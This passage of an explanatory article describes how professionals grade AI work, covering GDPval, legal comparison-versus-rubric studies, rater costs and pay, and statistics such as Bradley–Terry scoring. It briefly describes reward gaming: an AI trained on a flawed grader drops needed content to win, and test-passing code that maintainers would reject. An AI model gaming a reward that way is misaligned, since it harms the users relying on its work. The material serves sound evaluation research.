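# Using professionals to grade AI work and training automatic graders on their judgements

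## What does it mean to have professionals grade AI work?

Expert grading measures how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system does professional work. An evaluator gives the system a task from an occupation such as law, accountancy or nursing, and people who have worked in that occupation judge the result. Developers use the judgements to compare AI systems and to train new ones. Because experts charge for their time and can review only a limited number of outputs, developers also use the judgements to build programs that predict what an expert would decide. They run these programs on the many outputs that experts don't have time to grade.

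A *deliverable* is the finished piece of work that a task requires, such as a memo, spreadsheet or slide deck. An *expert rater* is someone with work experience in the relevant occupation who judges deliverables. An *automatic grader* is a program, now usually a language model, that predicts how an expert rater would judge a deliverable.

### What answer keys and software tests leave out

Much AI evaluation doesn't need an expert. A program can compare the output with an answer key if a task has one right answer, or run the output and check its behaviour if the task is to write software. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommends such checks wherever they fit because they are fast, cheap and reproducible.

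Automatic checks against an answer key can also reject correct answers that come in an unexpected form. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI systems can reproduce scientific results. A researcher at the company then found that the grading rejected "96.12" because the key had "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. After the team fixed the bugs and ran the model inside less restrictive software, the score rose to 95%.

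Much professional work has no single correct answer to grade against, unlike a numerical task, where a faulty answer key can be corrected. Two competent lawyers will draft the same indemnity clause in different words, and what counts as thorough research depends on whether the client wanted a quick market scan or due diligence for an acquisition. The eventual outcome does not settle how good the work was either. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how practising attorneys assess legal drafts, points out that a strong brief may fail because the facts or the judge were against it, while a weak one may win because the law plainly favoured its side.

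Automatic tests miss a lot even in software, which ought to be the best case for automatic checking. SWE-bench Verified uses tests to decide whether an AI system's code changes solve real problems from open-source projects. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, four maintainers of three such projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes ("PRs", or pull requests) without knowing where each came from. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, as they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had in fact adopted. Some of the rejected AI changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked, but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The models dated from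 2024 and 2025 and had a single attempt with no feedback, so the study is better evidence of what a test suite measures than of what current systems can do.

Expert raters can judge more than correctness. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's evaluation of AI on tasks from 44 occupations, reports that its graders often weighed structure, style, format and relevance too.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical example to explain why professionals are worth paying when almost anyone can say which of two documents reads better. A novice who reads an AI system's answer about a medical condition may judge it by its tone or length, while a clinician will check whether it gets the urgency right and whether its confidence matches the evidence. Goldfarb, Hall and their colleagues work at Forum AI, which builds expert-based graders,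 so they have a stake in the conclusion, but they do not claim that experts are good judges of everything. They rely on a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who held that expert intuition deserves trust where the field has regular patterns to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Long-range political forecasting does not meet that condition, and other professional tasks need to be assessed case by case.

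### From a task to an automatic grader

In an invented example, a small manufacturer is about to sign a supply contract with a clause that caps what the supplier must pay if something goes wrong. The manufacturer wants to know whether the cap would still hold if the supplier delivered late on purpose.

The process begins with a *task from real work*. A lawyer who has handled similar questions writes the request, attaches the contract and asks for a short memo to the client.

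The *deliverable* comes next, and in this example AI has written two versions. Memo A opens with the answer (the cap would probably not apply, because the clause makes an exception for deliberate breach) and recommends a change of wording before the client signs. Memo B gives the same answer on its third page. It covers the law more fully and mentions a deadline for notifying the supplier of a claim, which Memo A omits, but it makes no recommendation.

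Three lawyers now judge the memos *blind*, which means they see the request, the contract and both memos but aren't told where either memo came from. Each lawyer decides which memo is better. Choosing the better of two deliverables for the same task is called a *pairwise comparison*, though some studies also allow ties. Two of the lawyers prefer Memo A and one prefers Memo B.

The evaluator could instead have asked for scores against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, often with points, that a rater applies to a single deliverable. A rubric for the memo might award two points for a correct answer about the cap, one for the notice deadline and one for a recommendation, and deduct a point for any invented court case. Under this rubric both memos earn three points, although two out of three lawyers think Memo A is better. A different rubric might well have given them different scores. The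 legal rubrics that Yang and colleagues used were broadly similar, with points for structure, style and substance and deductions for fabricated or irrelevant material.

The verdicts go into a *table of judgements*:

| Expert rater | Preferred memo | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer 1 | A | The client can act on it |
| Lawyer 2 | A | The answer comes first |
| Lawyer 3 | B | A leaves out the notice deadline |

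Memo A won two of its three comparisons, with no ties, for a win rate of 67%. Three rows are far too few to build anything from. Yang and colleagues' dataset has 1,530 pairwise judgements on 30 legal tasks, plus 1,530 rubric scores.

Developers build the *automatic grader* from a table of about that size. It takes the request, the contract and the two memos as input and outputs "A" or "B". If it outputs "A" here, it matches two of the three lawyers, which is the most any single verdict could match because the lawyers disagree.

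A match on the memo would prove little if the developers had used the memo to build the grader. In the *check on held-out tasks*, they therefore keep some tasks, such as the summary of a lease, out of the building stage and compare the grader's verdicts on them with those of lawyers. They have to hold back whole tasks. If Lawyer 3's verdict on the memo were in the test while the verdicts of Lawyers 1 and 2 were in the training material, the grader would be tested on a question it had practically seen already. Yang and colleagues also recommend separating tasks in this way, because different versions of one deliverable have so much in common.

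A grader that passes is ready for *use in measurement or training*. In measurement, developers run it on the memos of each new AI system and track the win rates. In training, they turn its output into a reward and adjust an AI system to produce work that gets a higher reward. A grader used this way is called a *reward model*. The grader's mistakes matter more in training. If it has learned from Lawyers 1 and 2 only that short memos win, the AI system will learn to write short memos, and may leave out the notice deadline to keep them short.

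Goldfarb and colleagues followed most of these steps for AI answers about the news. They interviewed senior specialists and turned the interviews into written standards. A largely separate group of experts then applied the standards to a set of answers. The researchers refined an automatic grader to match those experts' labels as closely as they could, then tested it on answers they had set aside.

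### Graders made from language models

A language model judge is an ordinary language model, like those behind chatbots, that takes a piece of work and grading instructions and returns a verdict or a score. The same model could have written Memo A. Developers have two main ways to bring a judge's grades closer to experts' grades.

A *prompted grader* is a general model that developers give written instructions, criteria and perhaps a few examples from the table of judgements, without changing the model itself. For the memo, they might write that the reader is a business client who needs to know what to do, and include one or two earlier pairs with the lawyers' verdicts. A *fine-tuned grader* is a model whose weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, developers have adjusted using expert judgements. The lawyers' three verdicts would go into the training data with thousands of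 others, and nobody would need to explain why Memo A won. The drawback is that nobody can look up the reason afterwards, whereas anyone can read a prompt.

*Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026) is a small example of fitting a grader to human marks. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to mark projects category by category, because people could not have marked nearly as many, and compared the model's marks with human ones on a training set. The model marked every project ten times. The marks for the same project had an average standard deviation of 1.2 points out of 45, so a project's mark can differ by a point or so from one run to another.

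That is fairly steady, but a grader can give the same wrong mark ten times. Agreement among several models is also weak evidence that a mark is right, since, as Goldfarb and colleagues note, two models may both rate an answer "balanced" where a specialist would not. Anthropic advises calibrating language model judges closely against human experts and letting them answer "Unknown" when they have too little information to decide.

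### Where the idea comes from

The use of comparisons to measure quality is about a century old. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to place things on a scale for which no ruler exists, such as the excellence of handwriting. The starting point of Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, is that the impression a specimen makes on a judge varies from one occasion to the next. Two specimens of nearly equal quality will therefore sometimes change places, and two very unequal ones hardly ever will. The proportion of judgements that favour one specimen thus carries information about the distance between them. In the simplest version of the law, which assumes that all specimens vary equally and independently in the impression they make, the distance is

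S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x₁₂

where S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale, x₁₂ is the point on a standard normal curve below which the observed proportion lies, and the unit is the spread of a single specimen's impressions. For the memos the proportion is two thirds, x₁₂ is about 0.43, and Memo A stands about 0.61 units above Memo B. With three lawyers the figure is nearly worthless, as a single changed vote would turn it into −0.61. Thurstone also attached a condition to the use of the law with groups of judges, which is that the group must not be "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular elements of the specimen. Lawyers who prize brevity and lawyers who prize completeness might be just such a group.

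Automatic grading began in the 1960s with school essays. Ellis Page, who had taught English in the early 1950s, recalled in an interview with Viadero (1995), *Making the Grade*, having a box of papers to mark on weekends when the mathematics teachers did not. In December 1964, Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut. At least four teachers independently judged each of 272 high-school essays. A program measured 30 surface features of each essay, including commas, spelling errors and average word length, and a statistical regression found the weights that best predicted the teachers' ratings.

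The project also included a held-out check. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, Page applied weights derived from 138 essays to 138 essays by other students. A table headed "Which One is the Computer?" showed how far four teachers and the program, all unnamed, agreed with one another. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and the program did not stand out. Page was open about how the program did this. The teachers cared about qualities such as apt choice of words, which Page named "trins", while the program measured "proxes", rough correlates such as the share of uncommon words. It largely ignored word order, so an essay with its words shuffled would presumably have earned much the same grade. Even this early program could predict teachers' judgements without having their grounds for them, and modern graders have the same problem.

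AI systems were first trained on human judgements from people with no special expertise. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game and asked which clip was better. They fitted a reward model to the answers and trained the system to score well on it. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which people can recognise far more easily than they can specify. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a broad range of written requests at OpenAI. They used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, had them rank the outputs of language models, and fine-tuned a reward model to predict the rankings. Most of the requests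 were everyday ones, such as for ideas on regaining enthusiasm for one's career, and the contractors did not need professional expertise to judge the replies.

Judging contract clauses and care plans takes specialist knowledge, and developers have since looked for people who have it. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) described companies such as Mercor and Surge AI that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors to help improve AI models. By October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. Judging also takes longer than it did. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds to compare a pair of clips, while the professionals who graded for GDPval took more than an hour per comparison on average.

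## How is an expert grading study run, and what does it cost?

GDPval is a useful example because OpenAI published its recruitment rules, its grading procedure and how long grading took. It is meant to measure how well AI does paid work across the US economy. Nearly every step depends on people from the occupations it covers.

### Choosing and checking the tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector they picked up to five occupations with the highest total wages among those done mainly on a computer. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. This gave them 44 occupations, including lawyers, registered nurses, software developers, concierges, private detectives and film editors.

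People from these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks, at least 30 per occupation, based on work they had done. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable made by a human expert. In one task, shown on Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a manual on handling reservations, using one attached document that gives the steps and another that contains the screenshots. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. OpenAI released the requests and files for 220 tasks, five per occupation, and the human grading covers this subset.

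Before any AI output was graded, each task itself went through an average of five human reviews, and never fewer than three. OpenAI's models first flagged possible faults, such as a missing file or a request that seemed to need only five minutes' work. A generalist then checked the task against the project's requirements. Someone from the occupation checked that it was typical of the job and that a colleague could complete it with the material supplied, and a third expert sent it back to its writer until it was good enough. New writers had to get a practice task approved before contributing.

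The expert graders considered 89% of the public tasks well specified and 8% underspecified. Clear requests help with grading, because two graders who read a vague request differently will in effect judge different assignments. But they also make the tasks easier than much real work, in which finding out what the client wants is a large part of the job. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 did worse when they cut the requests to 42% of their length on average. They also left out work that needs conversation with colleagues, personal data or proprietary software. A high score on the legal tasks therefore covers only the part of lawyers' work that consists of producing documents from a clear brief.

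### Recruiting the experts

Patwardhan and colleagues advertised on platforms such as LinkedIn and approached some people directly. Applicants needed fluent English, at least four years of full-time work in the occupation, and a record of promotion, recognition and management responsibility. They had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Graders also filled in a questionnaire about their occupation. About one in ten applicants was accepted, and most of those lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

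Patwardhan and colleagues report that the experts who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. They brought in additional experts to do the grading, and the firm requirement for them was a minimum of four years' experience. A lawyer with four years' experience can judge a contract memo, but may miss things that a partner would notice.

None of the paper's authors did any grading, and nobody's pay depended on which model won. These rules matter because the company was comparing its own models with its competitors'. It also paid the experts for their training time. Live calls covered the grading standards, worked examples and common errors, and the experts could ask later questions at office hours or in a chat channel.

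A CV and a background check show that somebody did the job, and the quiz shows that they understood the instructions. Hiring filters can't show whether they are good at judging other people's work, because there is no answer key for checking the experts' grades either.

### Comparing deliverables blind

A grader opens the request, the reference files and a set of unlabelled deliverables, some from AI models and one from a human expert. The grader ranks the deliverables by how well they fulfil the request and records the reasons. Each ranking yields pairwise comparisons between a model's deliverable and the human one. The public leaderboard shows both the share of comparisons a model wins and the share it wins or ties, which can differ considerably. The research organisation Epoch AI takes its figures from this leaderboard. In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied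 47.6% of its comparisons.

The written reasons show why a deliverable lost. Patwardhan and colleagues had a language model sort these reasons into types of failure and found, for instance, that Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted a requested deliverable in 7.8% of samples and Claude Opus 4.1 in 1.8%. This sorting is less reliable than the verdicts. In October 2025 they reported that GPT-5 had the fewest problems with following instructions, but in the table they published with the 2026 conference version, such problems add up to about 10.0% of samples for GPT-5 and 8.5% for Claude.

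#### Why three outputs and three graders

A language model gives a different answer each time it runs, so one output may be unusually good or bad. Experts also differ in how they grade the same output. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore had each model do each task three times and had three people grade each output, giving nine comparisons per task and model.

Nine comparisons on one task tell an evaluator less than single comparisons on nine tasks would. The chance error in a model's overall win rate has three parts, and if the graders' errors are independent of one another, its variance is roughly

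variance = T/220 + O/660 + G/1,980

T is how much the model's chance of winning varies from task to task, O is how much it varies between outputs for the same task, and G is how much verdicts vary on the same output. The divisors are the numbers of tasks, outputs and judgements. Adding graders reduces only the last term.

For a model that wins about half the time (leaving ties aside), T, O and G add up to 0.25. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, would be 1.1 percentage points if all the variation came from the graders and 3.4 points if it all came from the tasks. The actual standard error is somewhere between these, so a two-point gap between two models may well be due to chance. Results for a single occupation are much less precise because they rest on five tasks. For lawyers, for example, the same calculation gives a standard error of between 7 and 22 points.

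#### How the blinding leaked

Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames, but some deliverables still revealed which model had produced them. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

Patwardhan and colleagues did not edit the style or content of deliverables, and they acknowledged that experts might have guessed where a deliverable came from. They could easily have deleted the word "Grok", but removing the em dashes and the first person would have changed the style that graders were supposed to judge, and the study would no longer have tested what the model produced.

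If a grader comparing two deliverables recognises the AI one, they also know that the other is human. They may then mark the AI work down out of distrust or worry about their own job, or mark it up out of admiration. Win rates don't show which of these happened, if any. Researchers can check whether graders recognised the AI work by asking them, after the verdict, which deliverable they think a person made. But a correct guess doesn't necessarily mean the grader recognised it, since they might guess "human" because the work was better.

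### What the judgements cost

The figures for grading time come from Patwardhan and colleagues' estimate of how much working time AI could save, in which an expert must first check what the model produced. Monitoring software recorded an average of 109 minutes per review. At the median US wage for each occupation, that time is worth $86 on average, or about $47 an hour. The cost of grading one model on the public tasks is then:

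- 220 tasks × 3 outputs × 3 graders = 1,980 judgements
- 1,980 × 109 minutes ≈ 3,600 hours
- 1,980 × $86 ≈ $170,000

That is about 21 months of full-time work for one person. The original study compared seven models, which at the same rate would take about 25,000 hours and cost about $1.2 million.

The estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. The 109 minutes is how long an expert took to grade a given task for the first time. Someone who has already read the contract and its attachments will grade the next memo about it faster. If the same three people graded all three of a model's outputs for a task, and the second and third outputs each took half as long as the first, the total would fall to about 2,400 hours. Ranking several models' deliverables in one sitting would spread the reading time over more of them.

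The wage figure is too low. Patwardhan and colleagues note that they chose experts with long experience, so median wages probably understate what they could charge. Wages also leave out the share kept by the firm that finds the experts. According to the market-research firm Sacra, experts at Mercor, one of the largest of these firms, earn more than $85 an hour on average, and contractors receive 60–70% of what clients spend.

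| Assumption | Expert hours per model | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| Reported time, median wages | 3,600 | $170,000 |
| Same wages, repeat gradings take half as long | 2,400 | $114,000 |
| Reported time, experts earn $85 an hour | 3,600 | $306,000 |
| The same, plus the supplier's share | 3,600 | $437,000–$510,000 |

None of these rows includes the cost of preparing the study, which took recruitment, training and 6,600 reviews, five for each of 1,320 tasks. Replacing 220 of the human deliverables, at 404 minutes and $361 each, would cost about $79,000. A developer pays for the preparation and the deliverables once, but each new model needs another 1,980 judgements. This is a large part of why OpenAI also built an automatic grader for the public tasks, although Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

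A cheaper design would often be nearly as precise. Suppose, for illustration, that T is 0.10, O is 0.05 and G is 0.10. The full design then has a standard error of 2.4 points. Using one grader per output instead of three raises the error only to 2.6 points and cuts the grading bill by two thirds. Keeping the full grading budget but spreading the 1,980 judgements over 660 tasks would lower the error to 1.5 points, though someone would have to write 440 more tasks. On these numbers, an evaluator who only wants to know how good a model is should add tasks before adding graders. An evaluator who wants to build an automatic grader needs the additional graders, because their judgements show how far experts agree.

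### Who the raters are and what they earn

OpenAI had help from outside vendors, which Patwardhan and colleagues thank without naming. The market for such help is now large. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to a New York Times article by Lora Kelley that ran in The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $930 a week each, or eleven hours of work at $85 an hour, so rating AI is probably a part-time job for most of them.

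Pay varies widely. Bloomberg Law reported in November 2025 that some professionals earned hundreds of dollars an hour, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) has the highest figure in its title. Most offers are far lower. The job board AITraining.jobs calculated a median of $50 an hour from 3,262 advertised rates in early December 2026, with a typical range of $35 to $150 (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). Those rates cover all kinds of AI training work, including transcription and coding. For law, medicine and finance alone, the site's *The AI Training Rate Card* lists roles open to US residents from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. These are also advertised rates, and some of the difference surely reflects different work.

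Rates can also fall quickly. Ngo (2025) relays a Business Insider report that Mercor closed a project on which thousands of workers earned $21 an hour, then offered them places on another at $16 (*World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*). GDPval's minimum was $40 an hour, with higher rates for some occupations and stronger CVs.

The firms that supply graders do much of their screening with AI. Advisor Perspectives reports that Mercor interviews recruits by automated video call. For Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a role at $50 to $60 an hour that includes writing evaluation materials, applicants need two or three years of experience and a bachelor's degree, or a current or recent master's course. They talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and then take a short paid test. These requirements are much lower than GDPval's four years in a named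 occupation, though Mercor does advertise the role as generalist. A developer who buys "expert" ratings still needs to ask whether they came from generalists or from people with years in the relevant occupation.

A feature by The Verge and New York magazine followed one such recruit, a writer given the pseudonym Katya. In the Chinese version, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an AI interviewer named Melvin asks Katya about her CV. Mercor then offers her work if she signs a contract, accepts a background check and installs monitoring software. She joins several hundred people who write sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and long lists of criteria for an ideal answer. Nobody tells her whose model it is. The project stops two days after she starts, and a supervisor later announces it is cancelled.

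### What can go wrong with the raters

*Weak credentials* are hard for an outsider to detect, because contractors work under strict non-disclosure agreements and studies rarely name them. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a mix of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who do this work in their off-hours, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Many of them will be good at rating work in some field, but a firm in a hurry may assign them to a different one. For her next project, Mercor had Katya, a content marketer, rate conversations that seemed to come largely from Malaysian and Vietnamese users practising English. Judging whether the chatbot followed instructions and struck the right tone may not take a specialist, but the results should not be treated as professional judgement. A published study can reduce doubts about credentials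 by reporting experience separately for task writers and graders, and by occupation.

Graders are tempted to rush when their pay or renewal depends on output. Patwardhan and colleagues monitored how long experts took, and reviewers flagged work that showed little effort. They also occasionally paid bonuses to increase throughput, subject to quality checks, which gave some graders a reason to hurry and to hide it. Time records can show that someone compared two forty-page reports in six minutes, but not whether someone who took an hour was reading closely or had the file open in another window. The written reasons help more, because a grader has to look at both financial models to explain why one is better.

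Conditions elsewhere in the industry are worse. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among the complaints of US data workers. Most such workers are not professionals grading work from their own field, and a union report is meant to collect complaints. Still, a rater who doesn't know the standard and has little time to work it out is likely to judge by length or layout, as a novice would.

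*Fatigue* is a risk because the work is long. At 109 minutes each, four comparisons fill a working day, and the fourth may get less attention than the first. GDPval's experts chose how much to grade in one session, and the items did not come in random order. If one model's outputs tended to arrive late in a session, tiredness could affect its win rate more than another's. Random order would spread the effect evenly across models at no cost.

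Insecure work makes the problem worse. Katya's second offer from Mercor came on a Sunday. She was to sign the contract and then join an introductory video call 45 minutes later, at half past six that evening. She had just lost one project without warning, so she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Her case is not evidence of how common this is. But a contractor who expects the work to vanish has good reason to ignore tiredness, so the study design should limit hours per day.

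*Raters who use AI to do the grading* are a newer threat, and the damage is the hardest to repair afterwards. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, and that several had lost their work for using AI to do it. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… slop to it*, which summarised the same investigation, says their job was to assess users' prompts and the chatbot's responses. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) says the project's rules forbid ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and even AI detectors. The dismissals show that some raters use AI and that OpenAI sometimes catches them, but not how many go unnoticed.

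If an expert pastes both versions of a contract memo into a chatbot and copies out the answer, the study pays an expert's rate for a model's judgement. Requiring written reasons doesn't prevent this, because the chatbot will write those too. The damage is greatest when developers use the judgements to test an automatic grader. Suppose a grader would match real experts 65% of the time, but one in ten of the judgements used to test it secretly came from the same grader. The measured agreement would rise to 0.9 × 65% + 10% = 68.5%, because the grader would match all of its own judgements.

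Checks for haste and fatigue also help somewhat with this. An evaluator can show a rater the same pair twice, some days apart and in reverse order, or include a deliverable with a serious error deliberately placed deep in an attachment. The human-written changes in METR's software study were a control of this kind. But if one comparison in ten is a control, a study on GDPval's scale needs 220 extra judgements per model, which cost about $19,000 at the reported rate.

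## Should experts compare outputs or score them against a list of criteria?

Two of the three lawyers preferred Memo A, but both memos got the same score on the short rubric. A lawyer who compares the memos makes one overall choice, deciding how much weight to give the early answer in Memo A and the notice deadline in Memo B. With a rubric, the lawyer answers small questions about one memo at a time, and whoever wrote the rubric has already decided how much each answer counts. The lawyer may never form a view on which memo is better.

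### How comparisons become scores

Counting votes is enough for two memos. An evaluator who wants to rank twenty AI systems has to turn many separate votes into one score per system, and the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each deliverable i has a score s_i, and the probability that a judge prefers i to j is

P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))

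The probability that a judge prefers Memo A depends only on the gap between the two memos' scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. If two thirds of judges prefer Memo A, the odds are two to one and the gap is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. The model is similar to Thurstone's law but uses a slightly different curve from the normal one.

Suppose there is also a Memo C, and 15 lawyers compare each pair. A beats B by 10 votes to 5, B beats C by 10 to 5, and A beats C by 12 to 3. By convention the scores add up to zero, so A gets 0.69, B gets 0 and C gets −0.69. These scores fit the votes perfectly. The gap between A and C is 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% probability that a lawyer prefers A, or 12 votes out of 15.

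Real votes rarely fit the scores exactly. If A had beaten C by only 9 to 6, no set of scores could match all three results. Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, would then find the scores at which each memo's expected number of wins equals its actual number (19 for A, 15 for B and 11 for C). Those scores are 0.37, 0 and −0.37. A's predicted share of the votes is then 59% against B and 68% against C, but its actual shares were 67% and 60%. A mismatch like this can be chance, but it can also mean that one score per memo is too few. For example, lawyers might prefer A to B because it is shorter, but find that A lacks something they want that C contains.

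Small panels are also a problem. If all three lawyers had preferred Memo A, the best-fitting gap would be infinite. The number of possible pairs grows from 3 for three memos to 190 for twenty, but an evaluator can leave most of them out because the model can relate two memos that were each compared with a third. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, collated 101 sets of comparisons from a range of disciplines to give guidance on how many judges and comparisons a study needs. A common check on the scores is to split the judges into two random groups, fit the scores separately for each, and see how well the two sets match.

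### How criteria become a total

Rubric arithmetic is simpler, but it involves more decisions. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a set of finance and legal questions for AI systems, let criteria carry weights from −10 to +10 and compute

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria that apply) / (sum of the positive weights)

A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so it lowers the score when the fault is present. With weights of this kind, a rubric for the two memos might look like this:

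| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the cap would probably not apply | +10 | yes | yes |
| Recommends a change of wording | +7 | yes | no |
| Mentions the notice deadline | +4 | no | yes |
| Cites a court case that does not exist | −9 | no | no |
| Score | | 17/21 = 81% | 14/21 = 67% |

If Memo B had cited an invented case, its score would fall to 5/21, or 24%. If the rubric's writer had instead given the deadline 7 points and the recommendation 4, Memo B would win by 81% to 67%. The three lawyers disagreed on exactly this point. They would still disagree under a rubric, but its writer would have settled the question for everybody before anyone had read the memos.

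Evaluators also have to decide what counts as success. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI on the work of junior investment bankers, gives each criterion a weight of 1, 3, 5 or 10, without deductions, and reports the weighted percentage of criteria that a deliverable passes. The best model tested, GPT-5.4, failed nearly half of the criteria and passed every criterion of critical weight on only 2% of tasks. Surge AI's GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long professional documents, is stricter. Its headline figure counts a task as passed only if the response meets every criterion, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models. The test has 1,275 criteria for 100 documents, or about 13 each. A model that met each of 13 criteria 92% of the time, independently, would pass only about a third of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with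 33.2%. All-or-nothing scoring makes sense if a single error would spoil the work, but it gives a nearly perfect answer the same score as a useless one.

### What happened when lawyers used both

It is hard to test which procedure gives better verdicts, because that requires already knowing which memo is better, which is what both procedures are meant to determine. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by generating legal work at set levels of quality. They took 30 tasks, with rubrics written by legal experts, from a private collection belonging to Harvey, a legal AI company. For each task, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write three versions, instructing it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including precision, completeness and nuance. A lawyer with more than 30 years in practice thought the differences realistically reflected how junior lawyers' work varies.

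The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US firms and took part through their pro bono programmes, and the data company Snorkel AI supplied the other 40. For each task, a lawyer received one version from each level and either scored all three against the rubric or compared every pair, with no ties allowed. Lawyers alternated between the two procedures from task to task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

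| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the version meant to be better (rubric ties count as half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The lawyers spent about 242 hours in all. Yang and colleagues valued that time at about $48,500, counting $1,000 an hour for the law firms' lawyers and $125 for Snorkel's. That is roughly $16 per judgement.

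That is far cheaper than GDPval's 109-minute comparisons, mainly because these lawyers worked much faster. They were asked to spend no more than 20 minutes on a judgement and told that they seldom needed to read a long source document in full. A lawyer who chooses between two memos in two minutes is giving an informed first impression and can't have checked the citations. The comparisons were also fast partly because the lawyer had already seen both versions by the third pairing. An evaluator who showed two new documents each time would save less.

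### Why the two metrics give such different impressions

The same judgements produced a rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150, which looks like an overwhelming lead, and a win rate of 67% against 54%, which looks like a modest one.

The win rate describes single verdicts, and a lawyer comparing two versions picked the intended one about two times in three. To calculate the rank correlation, Yang and colleagues first combined all the verdicts on each task, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons and averaging the rubric scores, then checked whether the three levels came out in the right order. Each pair of levels had about 17 comparisons per task. If every lawyer is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. The pooled comparisons were close to this, with the better level ahead in 93% of tasks for good against intermediate,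 83% for excellent against good, and 97% for excellent against intermediate.

Even after pooling, the rubrics ordered the same pairs correctly in only 60%, 53% and 57% of tasks. Averaging over more lawyers removes their individual errors, but the result still depends on the order the criteria imply. Adding lawyers therefore won't help if the criteria don't capture what makes the excellent version better.

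The rank correlation also exaggerates the difference between the procedures because it is coarse. With three levels and no ties, it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1 for a task, so a tiny difference between two average scores can lower it by 0.5 or more. The pooled result is the relevant measure for an evaluator who ranks AI systems on hundreds of votes. The choice of procedure matters much less for the win rate, which is more relevant to a partner who wants one colleague's opinion on two drafts.

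### What the lawyers were responding to

The rubrics did badly partly because the versions differed little on the criteria. When Yang and colleagues compared versions from different quality levels criterion by criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Where the scores differed, the better version scored higher only slightly more often than it scored lower. Excellent versions got more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%. All the versions came from one model with the same formatting instructions, so they probably shared much of their content. Some rubrics were also very short. One, for a question about which form to file, had only two criteria, which can hardly separate three levels of quality. A rubric that separates adequate memos from bad ones may be useless for separating excellent memos from good ones. Yang and colleagues accept that other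 rubrics might have done better.

Length also helps explain the success of the comparisons. In 99.3% of them, the version meant to be better was the longer one, and excellent versions were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. To see how much this mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent version in each pair was unchanged, but Claude had written a new lower-level version, which was longer than the excellent one by about as many words as the old one had been shorter. The lawyers preferred the excellent version 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

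A simple model splits the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q. Reversing the lengths reverses only L:

- 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703
- 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

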